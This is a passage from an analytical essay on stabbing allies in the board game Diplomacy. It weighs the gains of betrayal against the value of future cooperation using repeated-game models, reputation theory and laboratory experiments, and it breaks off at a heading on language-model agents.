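James shows how the map makes this worse for close allies. A line of provinces without centres runs across the board from Livonia to the western Mediterranean, with 17 centres on each side. Defenders can often hold this line against any number of attackers, so a solo usually takes all 17 centres on the winner's own side and one from beyond the line. In the winning example, England already had Tunis, on the far side, and on its own side lacked only the three home centres of Germany, its oldest and most useful ally. James advises making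 early partnerships sincerely, but avoiding both promises to share growth equally and long negotiations over safeguards against a stab.

In *Diplomacy and Game Theory*, David Rosen quantifies the temptation to betray an ally. In his simplified game, three equal players each choose whether to attack or support each of the other two. An attack earns one point, plus two if the third player supports it, minus one if the target attacks back. The target loses whatever the attacker gains. If two players support each other against the third, who attacks them both, each of the two earns two points. If one of them attacks the other as well, while still receiving that player's support against the third, the betrayer earns three. If all three attack each other, they earn nothing.

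This model covers a single turn, so a player who betrays an ally loses nothing later. Near the end of a real game, the player loses little, because the others have few turns left to help. An ally who expects the betrayal has a reason to betray first.

An alliance can't give both players what they want, but that doesn't mean most solos end with one long-standing ally betraying the other. James looked at about 130 solo wins on a large website between late 2019 and late 2021. Nearly 80 per cent ended with at least four players still alive, and nearly half with five or more. Hardly any came from a player who broke an apparent agreement to finish on 17 centres each. Winners had usually taken a neighbour's centres while several other players were still busy with one another. His figures cover only games that somebody won, so they don't measure how often an attempted stab failed. They also don't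 measure how many winners had broken a promise.

### The honest player's reply

An honest player can reject the assumption that both allies need a solo win. A shared draw has a definite value, and a failed stab may lose it. In the losing example, England could have proposed a three-way draw, worth a third of the pot under draw-size scoring and about 38 per cent under sum-of-squares. If the stab leads to a race that either England or Turkey must win, England needs a better than one-in-three chance of winning to gain from it under draw-size scoring, or better than one in two if a two-way draw was on offer.

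Sound play also tends to produce draws. Calhamer thought that nearly every position players actually reach would be a draw if everyone played their best. Richard Hucknall reaches the same conclusion in *A Diplomacy Game Should Always Result In A Draw*, provided that nobody drops out or fails to send orders and that all players always pursue the best result still open to them. On this view, a winning stab depends on a mistake by the victim, which a player can't count on.

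James objects that such a claim can't be disproved and that it discourages people from trying to win. Players do make mistakes, as Germany did when it left three centres empty. But Hucknall and Calhamer's objection still limits the case for stabbing, which is strongest against players who trust too much and weaker against those who keep one army at home.

Sharp, who detested alliances formed to secure a two-way draw, admitted that they very often succeed. Such draws don't always depend on trust. *Stable Two-Way Draws in Standard Diplomacy* describes five main positions in which each player controls an unbreakable line around 17 centres. Both can still hope for an eighteenth, but neither can take it by force. Reaching such a position is the difficult part. *HOW TO ACHIEVE A 2-WAY DRAW* warns that the third survivor would rather hand one of the two a solo than let them squeeze him out, so he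 must never get the chance. Even a split of 14, 12 and 8 centres is a poor starting point.

Some players want something other than a solo win. In *THE MANTRA FOR DIPLOMACY PLAYERS*, Birsan writes that if you have to force your way to the 18 centres a solo requires, "your diplomacy has failed". He would rather have the others agree that he played a masterful game. Someone with that goal has little use for a final stab, but Birsan's approach is not a better way to reach a solo.

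Players who do want to win can end an alliance without a betrayal by agreeing in advance on how it will end. Nobody then has to lie, and each ally knows when to start guarding the border. Calhamer describes partners who assign each other 17 specific centres and agree that whoever completes the set first may attack the other and win. Others take about 15 each and leave the last four open to both. Hazelton mentions written agreements that set when the alliance ends, after which either side may attack, although he counts using such a clause as a "legal" stab.

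A player can also announce that the alliance is over. Sharp thinks it far better to tell opponents what you intend if you don't need surprise. England needed surprise in the winning example. If it had given notice in Spring, Germany could have moved the army in Galicia to Silesia, which borders both Munich and Berlin. In Fall that army could have blocked the lone English unit heading for either city, and England would have finished the year with 17 centres.

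## When the future outweighs the gain from one betrayal

England's winning stab ended the game, so it had no later consequences. After most stabs, play continues and the attacker has to manage without the victim's help. Whether the stab benefits the attacker then depends on how much they would have gained from the alliance over the remaining turns.

### The sum for two allies

Suppose Austria and Germany are allies. Each turn, Austria gains v more supply centres from the alliance than it would alone, and after each turn the alliance has a chance d of lasting another turn. If Austria stabs Germany, it gains g more centres this turn than it would by keeping its word, and the alliance ends for good.

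If Austria keeps faith, it can expect d·v from the next turn, d²·v from the one after, and so on. These amounts add up to d·v/(1−d). Austria should therefore keep faith if

g ≤ d·v/(1−d).

Suppose Austria's alliance with Germany is worth half a centre per turn, or one centre per game year. Austria's horizon with Germany is the average number of further turns it can expect. If d is 0.8, the horizon is four turns, and a stab has to gain more than two centres to be worthwhile. If d is 0.5, the horizon is one turn, and the threshold falls to half a centre. The horizon rises steeply as d approaches 1. At 0.9 it is nine turns, and the threshold is 4.5 centres.

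The chance d accounts for two risks, that the game will end and that Germany will break the alliance first. If the game has a 95 per cent chance of another turn and Austria thinks Germany is 85 per cent likely to stay loyal, d is about 0.81. If a rumour lowers Austria's confidence in Germany to 60 per cent, d drops to 0.57 and the threshold to about two-thirds of a centre. A stab for one centre is now worthwhile, although nothing on the board has changed. The damage that a German attack would do makes waiting even riskier.

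So far, we have assumed that the victim stops helping but does not retaliate. Let s be what Austria gains or loses per turn after the stab, again compared with playing alone. The condition becomes g ≤ d·(v−s)/(1−d). The table keeps v at 0.5 and d at 0.8.

| Germany after the stab | s | Austria should keep faith if the stab gains no more than |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliates, costing Austria a centre every four turns | −0.25 | 3 centres |
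| Stops helping but does nothing else | 0 | 2 centres |
| Is too weak to stop Austria taking another centre every four turns | 0.25 | 1 centre |
| Is crippled and loses another centre to Austria every two turns | 0.5 | 0 centres |

In the last row, Germany is worth as much to Austria after a stab as it was as an ally, so any immediate gain justifies the stab. This is why Prosnitz advises crippling the victim.

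However, counting in centres can mislead. England's attack on Germany took three centres in both versions of the earlier example, but it won the game in one and probably lost it in the other. Near the end of a game, players need to measure g and v as chances of winning or shares of the pot.

### Counting back from a known last turn

If both allies know which turn is the last, d is zero on that turn and any gain favours a stab. If exactly four turns remain after this one and Germany is certain to stay loyal, Austria still has two centres to lose by stabbing now. But Germany has no reason to stay loyal on the last turn either, and Austria knows this.

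*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) analyses a game where two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or betray. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets more than 1 point (say 1.5) and the victim loses something (say 1 point). Both players know in advance how many rounds they will play.

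In the last round, betrayal earns more whatever the other player does, so both betray. In the round before, cooperating can't secure cooperation in the last round, so both betray there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Over 20 rounds, both players earn nothing, when steady cooperation would have earned them 20 points each.

In games without a last round, by contrast, Kreps and colleagues note that a wide range of outcomes can be stable, including steady cooperation and constant betrayal. An alliance is therefore possible when the future value of cooperation outweighs the gain from one betrayal, but it isn't guaranteed, because two players who expect betrayal from each other both have reason to betray.

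People don't behave as backward induction predicts, even when they know which round is the last. In many experiments, both players cooperated for at least some time and earned more than the theory predicted. Kreps and colleagues tried to explain this without assuming that the players were irrational.

### A small doubt about the other player

Their solution was to make one player slightly unsure about the other. Suppose Germany thinks there is a small chance that Austria can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Germany's previous move. Otherwise, Austria is an ordinary player who wants as many points as possible.

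If an ordinary Austria betrays Germany without provocation, Germany learns at once that Austria isn't a tit-for-tat player. Backward induction then applies to the rest of the game, and both players betray until the end. Austria earns at most 1.5 points from the betrayal and nothing afterwards. If Austria imitates tit-for-tat instead, Germany remains unsure and has a good reason to cooperate. Germany will earn a point in every remaining round if Austria really is a tit-for-tat player, and will lose only 1 point before it finds out if Austria isn't. With enough rounds left, Austria therefore earns more by imitating tit-for-tat than by betraying Germany.

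Let a be the lone betrayer's payoff, b the victim's, and q the chance that Germany gives to Austria being a tit-for-tat player. The paper calculates that an ordinary Austria is certain to play like a tit-for-tat player while more than (2a − 4b + 2q)/q rounds remain. If a is 1.5 and b is −1, this threshold is 72 rounds when q is 10 per cent and 16 when q is 50 per cent. The threshold doesn't depend on the length of the whole game, so a very long game would consist almost entirely of cooperation.

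A typical Diplomacy solo takes 20 to 24 rounds of talks. In a game that short, a 10 per cent doubt would not guarantee any cooperation, and even a 50 per cent doubt would guarantee it only for the first few rounds. But Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are loose, so cooperation could last much longer than the formula guarantees.

Cooperation still breaks down near the end. Each round leaves Austria with less future cooperation to protect, until a single betrayal is worth more than all the cooperation that remains. Germany can work this out too, so it either grows wary as the end approaches or betrays first. In the final round, only a real tit-for-tat player would cooperate.

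In another version of the model, Germany knows that Austria is an ordinary player, but Austria can't be sure that Germany knows. Austria keeps pretending to be a tit-for-tat player, and Germany pretends to believe it because they both benefit. An alliance between two Diplomacy experts may work like this, since neither has to believe that the other is incapable of betrayal.

In another version of the game, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other simply enjoys cooperating with someone who cooperates in return. Cooperation can then last until the final few rounds, but constant betrayal is also stable. If only one player thinks this about the other, cooperation never begins.

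Uncertainty about when the last round will come can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from exact, shared knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. Unlike tournament games with a fixed final year, ordinary Diplomacy games involve far more uncertainty than that, because they stop when somebody wins or the survivors agree to a draw.

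### What people learn when they know the end

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalysed data from that experiment and four others, covering 340 people in all. In Andreoni and Miller's ten-round games, cooperation in the first round rose from 36 per cent in players' first game to 86 per cent in their last, while cooperation in the final round fell from 14 per cent to zero.

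Embrey and colleagues then ran an experiment at New York University. Students played in pairs, in games of either four or eight rounds, and changed partners after each game. Each session had 20 or 30 games. In every version, each player earned 51 points per round if both cooperated and 39 if both betrayed. With the small temptation, a lone betrayer earned 63 points and the victim 22. With the large temptation, the betrayer earned 87 and the victim 5.

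These payoffs determine how confident a player must be in their partner before cooperation is worth the risk. In the eight-round game with the small temptation, if your partner cooperates until somebody betrays, cooperating throughout earns 8 × 51 = 408 points, while constant betrayal earns 63 + 7 × 39 = 336, which is 72 fewer. If your partner always betrays, cooperating in the first round loses you 17 points. Cooperation is therefore the better choice if you think the chance of a cooperative partner is above 17/(72 + 17), or about 19 per cent.

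| Temptation | Rounds | Confidence needed | Cooperated in first round | Cooperated in last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4 | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Large | 8 | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| Small | 4 | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| Small | 8 | 19% | 88% | 3% |

The cooperation rates come from the 16th game onwards, when the players were experienced. The games in the two middle rows differ in length but require the same confidence, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between their first-round cooperation rates. A longer game therefore seems to encourage cooperation mainly by making cooperation more valuable, rather than because people find it harder to reason backwards through eight rounds than through four. This supports the logic of the gain-against-future condition, even in games with a known end.

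With practice, more players adopted what the researchers call a threshold strategy. They cooperated until a certain round, as long as their partner did, and then betrayed for the rest of the game. In the eight-round game with the small temptation, 57 per cent of players' choices fitted such a strategy in the first game and 89 per cent in the last. Prosnitz and Sharp recommend a similar strategy for Diplomacy, although the students couldn't talk to one another and apparently learned it from experience.

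But once many people plan a late betrayal, each has a reason to betray before the others do. The best reply to a partner who will betray in round six is to betray in round five. In the same version of the game, the most common round for a first betrayal, excluding betrayals in round one, moved only about one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each player's choices and simulated 1,000 games. In the simulations, first-round cooperation stayed above 80 per cent in the version most favourable to it, but soon fell below 10 per cent in the other three.

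The simulations only partly support the 1982 explanation. Removing the most cooperative players made cooperation break down only somewhat faster. Players also changed their expectations considerably as they met new partners, whereas the 1982 model concerns a single game.

### Telling the truth until the stakes are high

In the prisoner's dilemma, players judge each other only by their actions. Diplomacy players also exchange messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs, which game theorists call cheap talk. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) examines how someone can become believable under these conditions and when they benefit from exploiting that credibility.

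Suppose an adviser, who may be a friend or an enemy, repeatedly gives information to a listener who must act on it and later learns whether it was true. A friend always tells the truth, while an enemy wants the listener to make bad decisions but loses the listener's trust after a single lie. The enemy therefore has an incentive to tell the truth while little is at stake and save the lie for an important decision. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, describe this as an enemy behaving like a friend, in a partnership that lasts until somebody exploits it for gain.

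In Sobel's account, an adviser gains credibility by consistently supplying information that is both accurate and valuable, so a hostile adviser must give the listener real help before the lie. A Diplomacy player who has been honest only about an unimportant fleet has given an ally little reason to trust them about Munich.

How quickly trust grows depends on how often the listener expects a schemer to tell the truth. Suppose Germany initially thinks Austria is equally likely to be honest or a schemer who tells the truth half the time. An honest Austria is twice as likely as a schemer to make a true statement. One true statement therefore raises the chance that Austria is honest to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.67. A second true statement raises it to 0.8, while one lie would reduce it to zero.

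| True statements so far | Schemer tells the truth half the time | Schemer tells the truth 90% of the time | Schemer never lies before the big turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

In the last column, a clean record is no evidence of honesty, because a patient schemer would have the same record. The method Sharp recommends therefore works best against players who expect liars to lie often. If every player expected schemers to wait for the decisive turn, early honesty would not persuade anyone to leave a home centre empty.

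### Do people trust a clean record too much?

Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested this in Paris with 417 people, mostly undergraduates. Each game paired a sender with a receiver for 20 periods. In each period, the sender saw a randomly chosen 0 or 1 and sent a message about it, which could be false. The receiver then picked any number from 0 to 1 and earned more the closer it was to the true number. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The others were people, who earned more the further the receiver's pick was from the true number. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

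Receivers learned after each period whether the message had been true. The experimenters limited how many true and false messages each human sender could send, so each told about ten lies over the 20 periods. Receivers knew this, but they didn't know when the lies would come.

Standard theory predicted that 14 per cent of human senders would tell the truth for four periods and lie in the fifth. The predicted share is low because the tactic would become less effective if many senders used it, as receivers would believe the early messages and distrust the fifth. In the experiment, 28 per cent of human senders used the tactic. They averaged 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for senders who lied earlier, although the theory predicted equal earnings.

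The tactic succeeded because most receivers trusted a clean record too much. After four true messages, a receiver was more likely to be facing a person about to lie than the truthful computer, but 57 per cent of receivers who had heard only the truth trusted the fifth message at least as much as the fourth. Another 24 per cent had grown more trusting over the first four periods but became cautious in the fifth. This cautious group had expected earnings of 695 points over the five periods, compared with 615 for the 57 per cent.

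Ettinger and Jehiel could explain most of this by assuming that about a quarter of the players reasoned fully and the rest more crudely. A crude receiver expects a human sender to lie half the time in every period, as in the table's first set of probabilities. Such a receiver would start with a 20 per cent chance of facing the computer, raise it to 80 per cent after four true messages, and so see only a 10 per cent chance of a lie in the fifth period.

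Doubling the weight of the fifth period or halving the share of truthful computers barely changed how often people used the tactic, although standard theory predicted a difference in both cases. Telling receivers what the senders wanted made little difference in the first two games, but people learned something from playing more.

This is good evidence for the older view's claim that honesty makes people careless at the wrong moment. But the game was unusually favourable to betrayal, because senders could benefit from trust only by abusing it. A sender who told the truth to a trusting receiver earned almost nothing that period, while a known liar still earned about 25 of a possible 100 points in an ordinary period, because the receiver's best choice was a number halfway between 0 and 1. In the terms used for Austria and Germany, v was negative. By contrast, a Diplomacy player who lies to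 an ally gives up support that may be worth several centres.

Listeners can also protect themselves by limiting what they risk. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) presents a related model in which one of two players controls the stakes. If their conflict of interest may be large, the stakes start small and grow over time. Diplomacy players can do something similar by cooperating on one minor attack before they remove the units between them. They have less control over the stakes near the end, when a single promise may suddenly decide the game.

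### When a reputation for honesty pays

In the models so far, the honest player has been a machine or a fixed type. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) lets honest people plan. One patient player meets a long series of opponents, each of whom plays only once. In each round, the patient player privately learns which actions are possible and how much each action would reduce their payoff, then announces an action. Both sides then act at the same time. Each opponent hears the current announcement and knows whether the patient player kept each earlier one.

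The patient player may be honest or opportunistic. Both types choose what to announce, but an honest player always does it, while an opportunist can do something else. Both want the highest payoff, so an honest player may still announce something unfriendly. This is much like Ohlman's rule for a true blue player, who may attack anyone they haven't promised to leave alone.

The paper's example is a firm that can supply high or low quality to a new customer each round. Suppose high quality is cheap to produce 80 per cent of the time. The firm earns 1 point by supplying it to a trusting customer when it is cheap, but loses 1 point when it is expensive. The firm earns 2 points by supplying low quality to a trusting customer, and nothing by supplying low quality to a customer who doesn't trust it.

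A firm that has to supply high quality every time to keep its customers averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. A firm whose word customers believe averages 0.8, because it can announce high quality when that is cheap to supply and low quality when it isn't. A true blue player has the same advantage over a carebear, because they can adapt as the position changes without giving up their reputation.

However, customers may not believe a truthful firm. Suppose the firm can always choose high or low quality, and customers think that only an opportunist would announce high quality. An honest firm then gains nothing by announcing it, so it announces and supplies low quality. Customers stay away, and nothing corrects their mistaken belief. Honest and opportunistic firms both earn zero, however patient they are. The equivalent in Diplomacy would be players treating every generous offer as a trick, so that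 honest players stop making them.

The result changes if circumstances occasionally leave the firm no choice of quality. Suppose it can supply only high quality in 1 per cent of rounds, and only low quality in another 1 per cent. An honest firm must then sometimes announce high quality, so customers can no longer treat that announcement as proof of opportunism. Whenever they doubt an announcement and the firm keeps its word, they have reason to trust the firm more. This can happen only a limited number of times before they believe it. A sufficiently patient firm is therefore certain to average at least about 0.78 points, close to the 0.8 it would earn if customers always believed it.

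The guarantee also applies to opportunists, who can copy an honest firm and do at least as well. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore show that a reputation for honesty can be valuable, but they don't show that people who would never betray anyone do better than people who keep their word only while it benefits them. The older view accepts that such a reputation can be valuable but denies that people who would never betray anyone do better.

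In one extension of the result, the player makes an announcement before knowing which actions will be possible, so even an honest player occasionally breaks a promise. For example, a Diplomacy player might promise to support an ally next turn, but an enemy might dislodge the army needed to do so. The result still holds if such failures are rare and players make each possible announcement at least occasionally, even if only by accident.

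*Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) considers a patient player whose opponents remember only a limited number of past rounds. In the class of games it covers, it is never optimal for that player to exploit a good reputation and restore it later. White's success against his Russian ally therefore seems less worth copying, since his earlier betrayals had already lost him so much cooperation.

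All these results also concern statements that others can check. In an experiment on financial markets, Villeval and her co-authors found that when people could build a reputation, they replaced lies that others could detect with lies they could deny. In Diplomacy, reputation probably has more effect on promises about moves, which everyone can compare with the orders, than on Sharp's false motives or Berch's invented gossip.

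### Where the models don't fit Diplomacy

Most of these models repeat the same choice or vary only the stakes. In Diplomacy, the value of the alliance, the gain from a stab and the horizon all change during the game. As two allies defeat their neighbours, they have fewer places left to expand together. Their armies also move away from home, which leaves more centres for a traitor to take. The invented figures below illustrate how quickly the balance can shift.

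| Stage | Value of alliance per turn (v) | Chance of a further turn (d) | Threshold | Gain from a stab (g) | Keep faith? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 centres | 1 | Yes |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 centres | 2 | Only just |
| Late | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.4 centres | 3 | No |

The total number of centres is also fixed, whereas two players who cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can keep earning points forever. So even without a final year, allies who each want a solo win know that their alliance must end. But they usually can't tell which turn will be its last, and that uncertainty may keep them cooperating for longer than backward induction would suggest.

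A betrayed player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can always betray in return, but in Diplomacy a profitable betrayal may leave the victim unable to respond. Unlike the firm's customers, who each play once and leave, a victim who survives may spend the rest of the game taking revenge or, as Munro observed, may work with the liar again when it suits them.

The two-player calculation also leaves out the five other powers. If Russia is willing to replace Germany as Austria's ally on similar terms, Austria loses almost no future cooperation by stabbing Germany. If the stab also frightens Russia away, the loss may be double. Unlike a customer in the honesty model, who always knows whether the firm kept its word, Russia may never have heard what Austria promised.

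Finally, the potential victim of a stab in Diplomacy can reduce what the attacker would gain from it. In the earlier example, one German army in Munich would have denied England the immediate win. Keeping that army out of the fight against Turkey would have made the alliance slightly less valuable to both players, but it would also have given England much more reason to keep its promise.

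## How far news of a betrayal travels

In Diplomacy, when Austria attacks Germany after promising peace, Germany knows at once that Austria has broken its word. The other five players didn't hear the promise. They see an attack, which is ordinary in the game, and have to guess whether it broke a promise.

| What Austria does | What Germany knows | What Russia sees |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks after promising peace | Austria broke a promise | An attack |
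| Attacks after refusing to promise anything | Austria broke no promise | The same attack |
| Holds instead of giving promised support | Austria broke a promise | An army holding |
| Attacks after supporting Germany for three years | Austria betrayed an ally | The end of a long alliance |

Germany can complain to Russia that Austria broke a promise, but it has a reason to do so even if Austria promised nothing, because the complaint may bring help. Austria has as much reason to reply that Germany was about to attack. Russia therefore learns more from their past orders than from what either of them says. Three years of Austrian support and a row of German centres left empty are good evidence that the two had an agreement. This is a problem for the older view, because the one large betrayal it recommends is the kind that bystanders recognise most easily, while the small lies it warns against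 often don't show on the board.

An honest Austria can't easily disprove a false story about a promise it never made. It can protect itself by negotiating in groups of three, so that another player hears what it agreed to, or by signing an agreement that Germany could later show to Russia. With either precaution, Austria would lose more by betraying its partner, so its promise is easier to believe. Even a promise made in private may get out. White complains that novices repeat everything they hear, word for word, to everybody.

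### Adding the neighbours to the sum

The two-player condition, g ≤ d·v/(1−d), weighs the gain from a stab only against the loss of Germany's future help. Now let w be what a neighbour's cooperation is worth to Austria per turn, and p the chance that this neighbour learns of the betrayal and stops cooperating. With two neighbours, the condition becomes

g ≤ d·(v + p₁w₁ + p₂w₂)/(1−d).

If v is half a centre and d is 0.8, as before, the threshold is 2 centres. Two neighbours, each worth 0.25 centres a turn and each with an even chance of finding out, together add 0.25 to v and raise the threshold to 3 centres. If both are certain to find out, it rises to 4. A stab for 3 centres would therefore be a clear gain if neither neighbour found out and a clear loss if both did.

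Bystanders matter less as the end approaches. At d = 0.5, the same two neighbours, with the same even chance of finding out about the betrayal, add only a quarter of a centre to the threshold. The formula also assumes that the neighbours' cooperation would have lasted as long as Germany's.

The assumption that a neighbour who learns of the betrayal will stop cooperating with Austria is more doubtful. If Russia needs Austria's help against Turkey, it may disapprove but carry on as before, so that p is close to zero however far the news travels. If Russia was already fighting Germany, it may welcome the betrayal. Suppose one neighbour, whose cooperation is worth 0.25 centres a turn, is certain to stop cooperating, while the other gives Austria an extra 0.25 a turn out of gratitude. The two effects cancel out, and the threshold returns to 2 centres.

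### Why would a bystander punish anyone?

Russia can respond to Austria's stab by moving an army back to the Austrian border as a precaution. It can also punish Austria by attacking it or helping Germany, but that would set back Russia's own plans much more. Each bystander would prefer that somebody else punish Austria, so it isn't obvious that anybody will.

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that self-interested people who keep changing partners can sustain a norm in which someone who cheats one member of the community is punished by others. This can work even when each member knows only what has happened to them personally. Anyone who has cheated or met a cheat then stops cooperating with everybody. If eight people pair up at random each round, one betrayal leaves two people refusing to cooperate. There may be four after the next round and eight after the third.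 People stay honest because they fear this collapse, which eventually hurts the cheat too.

Refusal to cooperate can spread from player to player without gossip, but it punishes the innocent along with the guilty. It is also slow in a large community, because the number of people refusing can at most double each round, so reaching a thousand people takes at least ten rounds. In laboratory games, people have developed a cooperative norm in fixed pairs but failed to do so when partners changed at random.

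Kandori's other result requires more information. If each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that the community updates systematically, members can sustain any outcome that benefits them all. They can then direct the punishment at the person who earned it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, similarly distinguish groups by size. Exclusion and punishment are powerful in small groups that can observe each member's behaviour accurately, while large groups with less information have to rely on the spread of non-cooperation.

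A Diplomacy table is certainly small enough for players to single out a traitor, provided they can tell who broke a promise.

### What a new name does to punishment

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models what happens when cheats can discard the name that carries their record. Each round, a large population pairs up at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 point each, while a lone cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. Some players leave after each round, and the same number of newcomers replace them. Everyone can see each name's full record.

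If names are permanent, a short punishment is enough to deter cheating. A player who cheats gains 1 extra point. In the next round, the new partner cheats in return and the offender must not retaliate, so the offender loses 1 point instead of gaining 1. The punishment therefore leaves the offender 2 points worse off, and cheating brings no net gain on average if the offender is at least 50 per cent likely to play the next round. A partner who fails to punish has also broken the rule and is punished next. Punishers in this model lose nothing by punishing, because they collect 2 points. A Diplomacy player who sends armies to punish Austria may well lose ground elsewhere, so bystanders in Diplomacy have a stronger reason to leave punishment to others.

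If players can freely change their names, a cheater can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. Everyone could agree to stop cooperating for good after the first betrayal, but then a single mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for the whole community. The workable solution is for veterans to sometimes cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway. This discourages established players from cheating and then changing their names, because they would have to go through the same treatment again.

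If 10 per cent of players leave each round and mistakes are very rare, veterans must cheat newcomers in about 58 per cent of their meetings, according to Friedman and Resnick's formula. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but each can expect to lose about 0.05 points in the first round, while a veteran gains about 1.06. The average payoff across the population is 0.95 points per round instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes.

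An entry fee would also discourage people from changing names, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out honest players who are poor. Friedman and Resnick preferred to have a trusted intermediary give each person one permanent pseudonym per community, without revealing who is behind it. Players could still use a different name, but others would distrust them. Cooperation then works as well as it does under real names, because each player's record still follows them.

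Players can't change their names within a game of Diplomacy. Between games, a website's operators can decide whether a player's record carries over. Hiding usernames during play, as CICERO's league did, separates players from their records more completely than letting them change names freely, because all seven players are newcomers in every game and there are no veterans to make them earn trust.

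### Grudges from one game to the next

Where players know one another, a bad reputation is hard to lose. White guarantees that losing a reputation as a liar takes ten times as long as gaining one. White presumably did not measure this, but a simple calculation shows how such a ratio can arise. If honest players keep 95 per cent of their promises and liars keep 85 per cent, a broken promise is three times as likely to come from a liar (15 per cent against 5). A kept promise is only about 1.1 times as likely to come from an honest player, because liars also keep most of their promises. It therefore takes about ten kept promises to make up for one broken one.

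Some players try to build a reputation for taking revenge. In *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory*, a LessWrong post, Yvain (2010) describes playing Italy on a larger map than usual. Turkey betrayed him, so he decided to help Germany, Turkey's main rival, win. He took his units off the German border, invited Germany in, and used the rest of his forces to support German attacks on Turkey. Turkey fell from near the top to a distant third, and Yvain did very badly when he could have had a mediocre finish. He admitted that he acted mostly out of rage, but he often played against the same people and expected them to be more hesitant to betray him again.

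If he was right, his revenge means that anyone who stabs him in the future has more to lose. The revenge also gave Germany a large advantage that had little to do with how well Germany had played, and several readers objected. One of them, JRM, had played a few dozen games at college, where nobody carried vengeance from one game to the next because it seemed wrong. He thought people should try to win the current game, and that lying within it isn't dishonest. Another reader thought it was legitimate to throw a game to build a reputation for revenge, but warned that once one player does it, everyone else has to as well.

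They were less tolerant of promises with outside enforcement. Yvain had won another game as Britain after he and France's player swore a permanent alliance in a separate role-playing game, where breaking the oath would have cost them their land and titles. The two trusted each other so completely that Britain could occupy the French centre of Brest to convince Germany they were at war. JRM called such deals cheating. Somebody suggested that in later games the other players would learn to destroy the pair first. The reply was that people would also gang up on a player with loaded dice, but that wouldn't make the dice fair.

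A reputation for honesty can also carry over to later games. Yvain asked a religious friend, who was playing India, to swear before God not to attack him. The friend swore, and both moved their forces away from the border. Yvain planned to seek him out as an ally in future games, which is the benefit Ohlman claims for a true blue player. But people who are honest elsewhere in life aren't always honest in Diplomacy. Yvain had named Alicorn, another LessWrong member, as someone whose word he would trust, but had to add in a footnote that she thought anyone who sat down to play without a prior agreement had given up the right to complete honesty from her.

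One reader proposed a compromise between the two views: he would announce that he kept his agreements in about 70 per cent of his games. He reasoned that others would still do best to work with him, and that he could profit from betrayal in the remaining 30 per cent. A second reader said he would choose a partner who promised 80 per cent. A third doubted that anyone could check, and claimed that even 50 games would hardly distinguish a 70 per cent player from a 50 per cent one. That is too pessimistic, because 35 faithful games out of 50 would be nearly three standard deviations above the 25 expected from a 50 per cent player. However, even ten games of Diplomacy take a long time, and over ten games a 50 per cent player has about a 17 per cent chance of being faithful in seven or more.

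The best objection was that a player free to choose would betray his allies in the 30 per cent of games where it helped him most, so the average would do little to reassure an ally with three empty centres. The proposer answered that he would decide by a secret die roll before each game, but nobody could check whether he had kept rolling until he liked the result.

### When the gossip may be false

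So far, bystanders have heard either the truth or nothing. *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022) models small groups in which the news itself may be a lie. The agents talk in pairs about how honest one member of the group is, and each tries to appear as honest as possible. Liars praise agents who speak well of them and criticize the others. They also keep each lie close to what the listener already believes. Most agents have a 10 per cent chance of visibly "blushing" when they lie. If they don't blush, listeners must judge the message by its content and source.

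In the main set-up, one agent told the truth 97 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent. The third was mostly dishonest, but the paper gives two different figures for how often it told the truth, 27 and 14 per cent. The researchers ran each version 100 times and measured each agent's reputation, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the honesty that others attributed to it.

| Behaviour of the least honest agent | Its average reputation |
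|---|---|
| Lies most of the time | 0.2 |
| Lies every time | 0.4 |
| Lies every time, attacks rivals' reputations and never blushes | 0.45 |

Lying every time did better than lying most of the time because an agent that sometimes spoke sincerely about itself would admit to being unreliable. Listeners tend to believe such admissions. In one run with fairly trusting listeners, the liar began with a high reputation, then confessed twice to the same agent. That agent repeated the news to the third agent four times, and the liar's reputation never recovered. Scepticism about surprising claims protects agents from slander, but it also slows accurate reports. When listeners were more sceptical, the same news took almost twice as long to convince the third agent.

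When the third agent was an ordinary liar, the most honest agent's reputation averaged about 0.65, below the 0.7 of the somewhat less honest agent. In some runs the other agents believed it, and in others its reputation settled near 0.3. It said what it thought even when the group disagreed, so its statements looked like lies, whereas a liar told the others roughly what they already believed. On average, honest agents still had much better reputations than liars. The special deceptive strategies gained less in groups of four or five than in groups of three.

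The simulation applies most closely to Diplomacy when players make claims that others can't check against orders, such as Berch's invented gossip. Reputation was also the only thing the agents could gain, since there were no supply centres that it could help them win.

### Lying and memory among language-model agents

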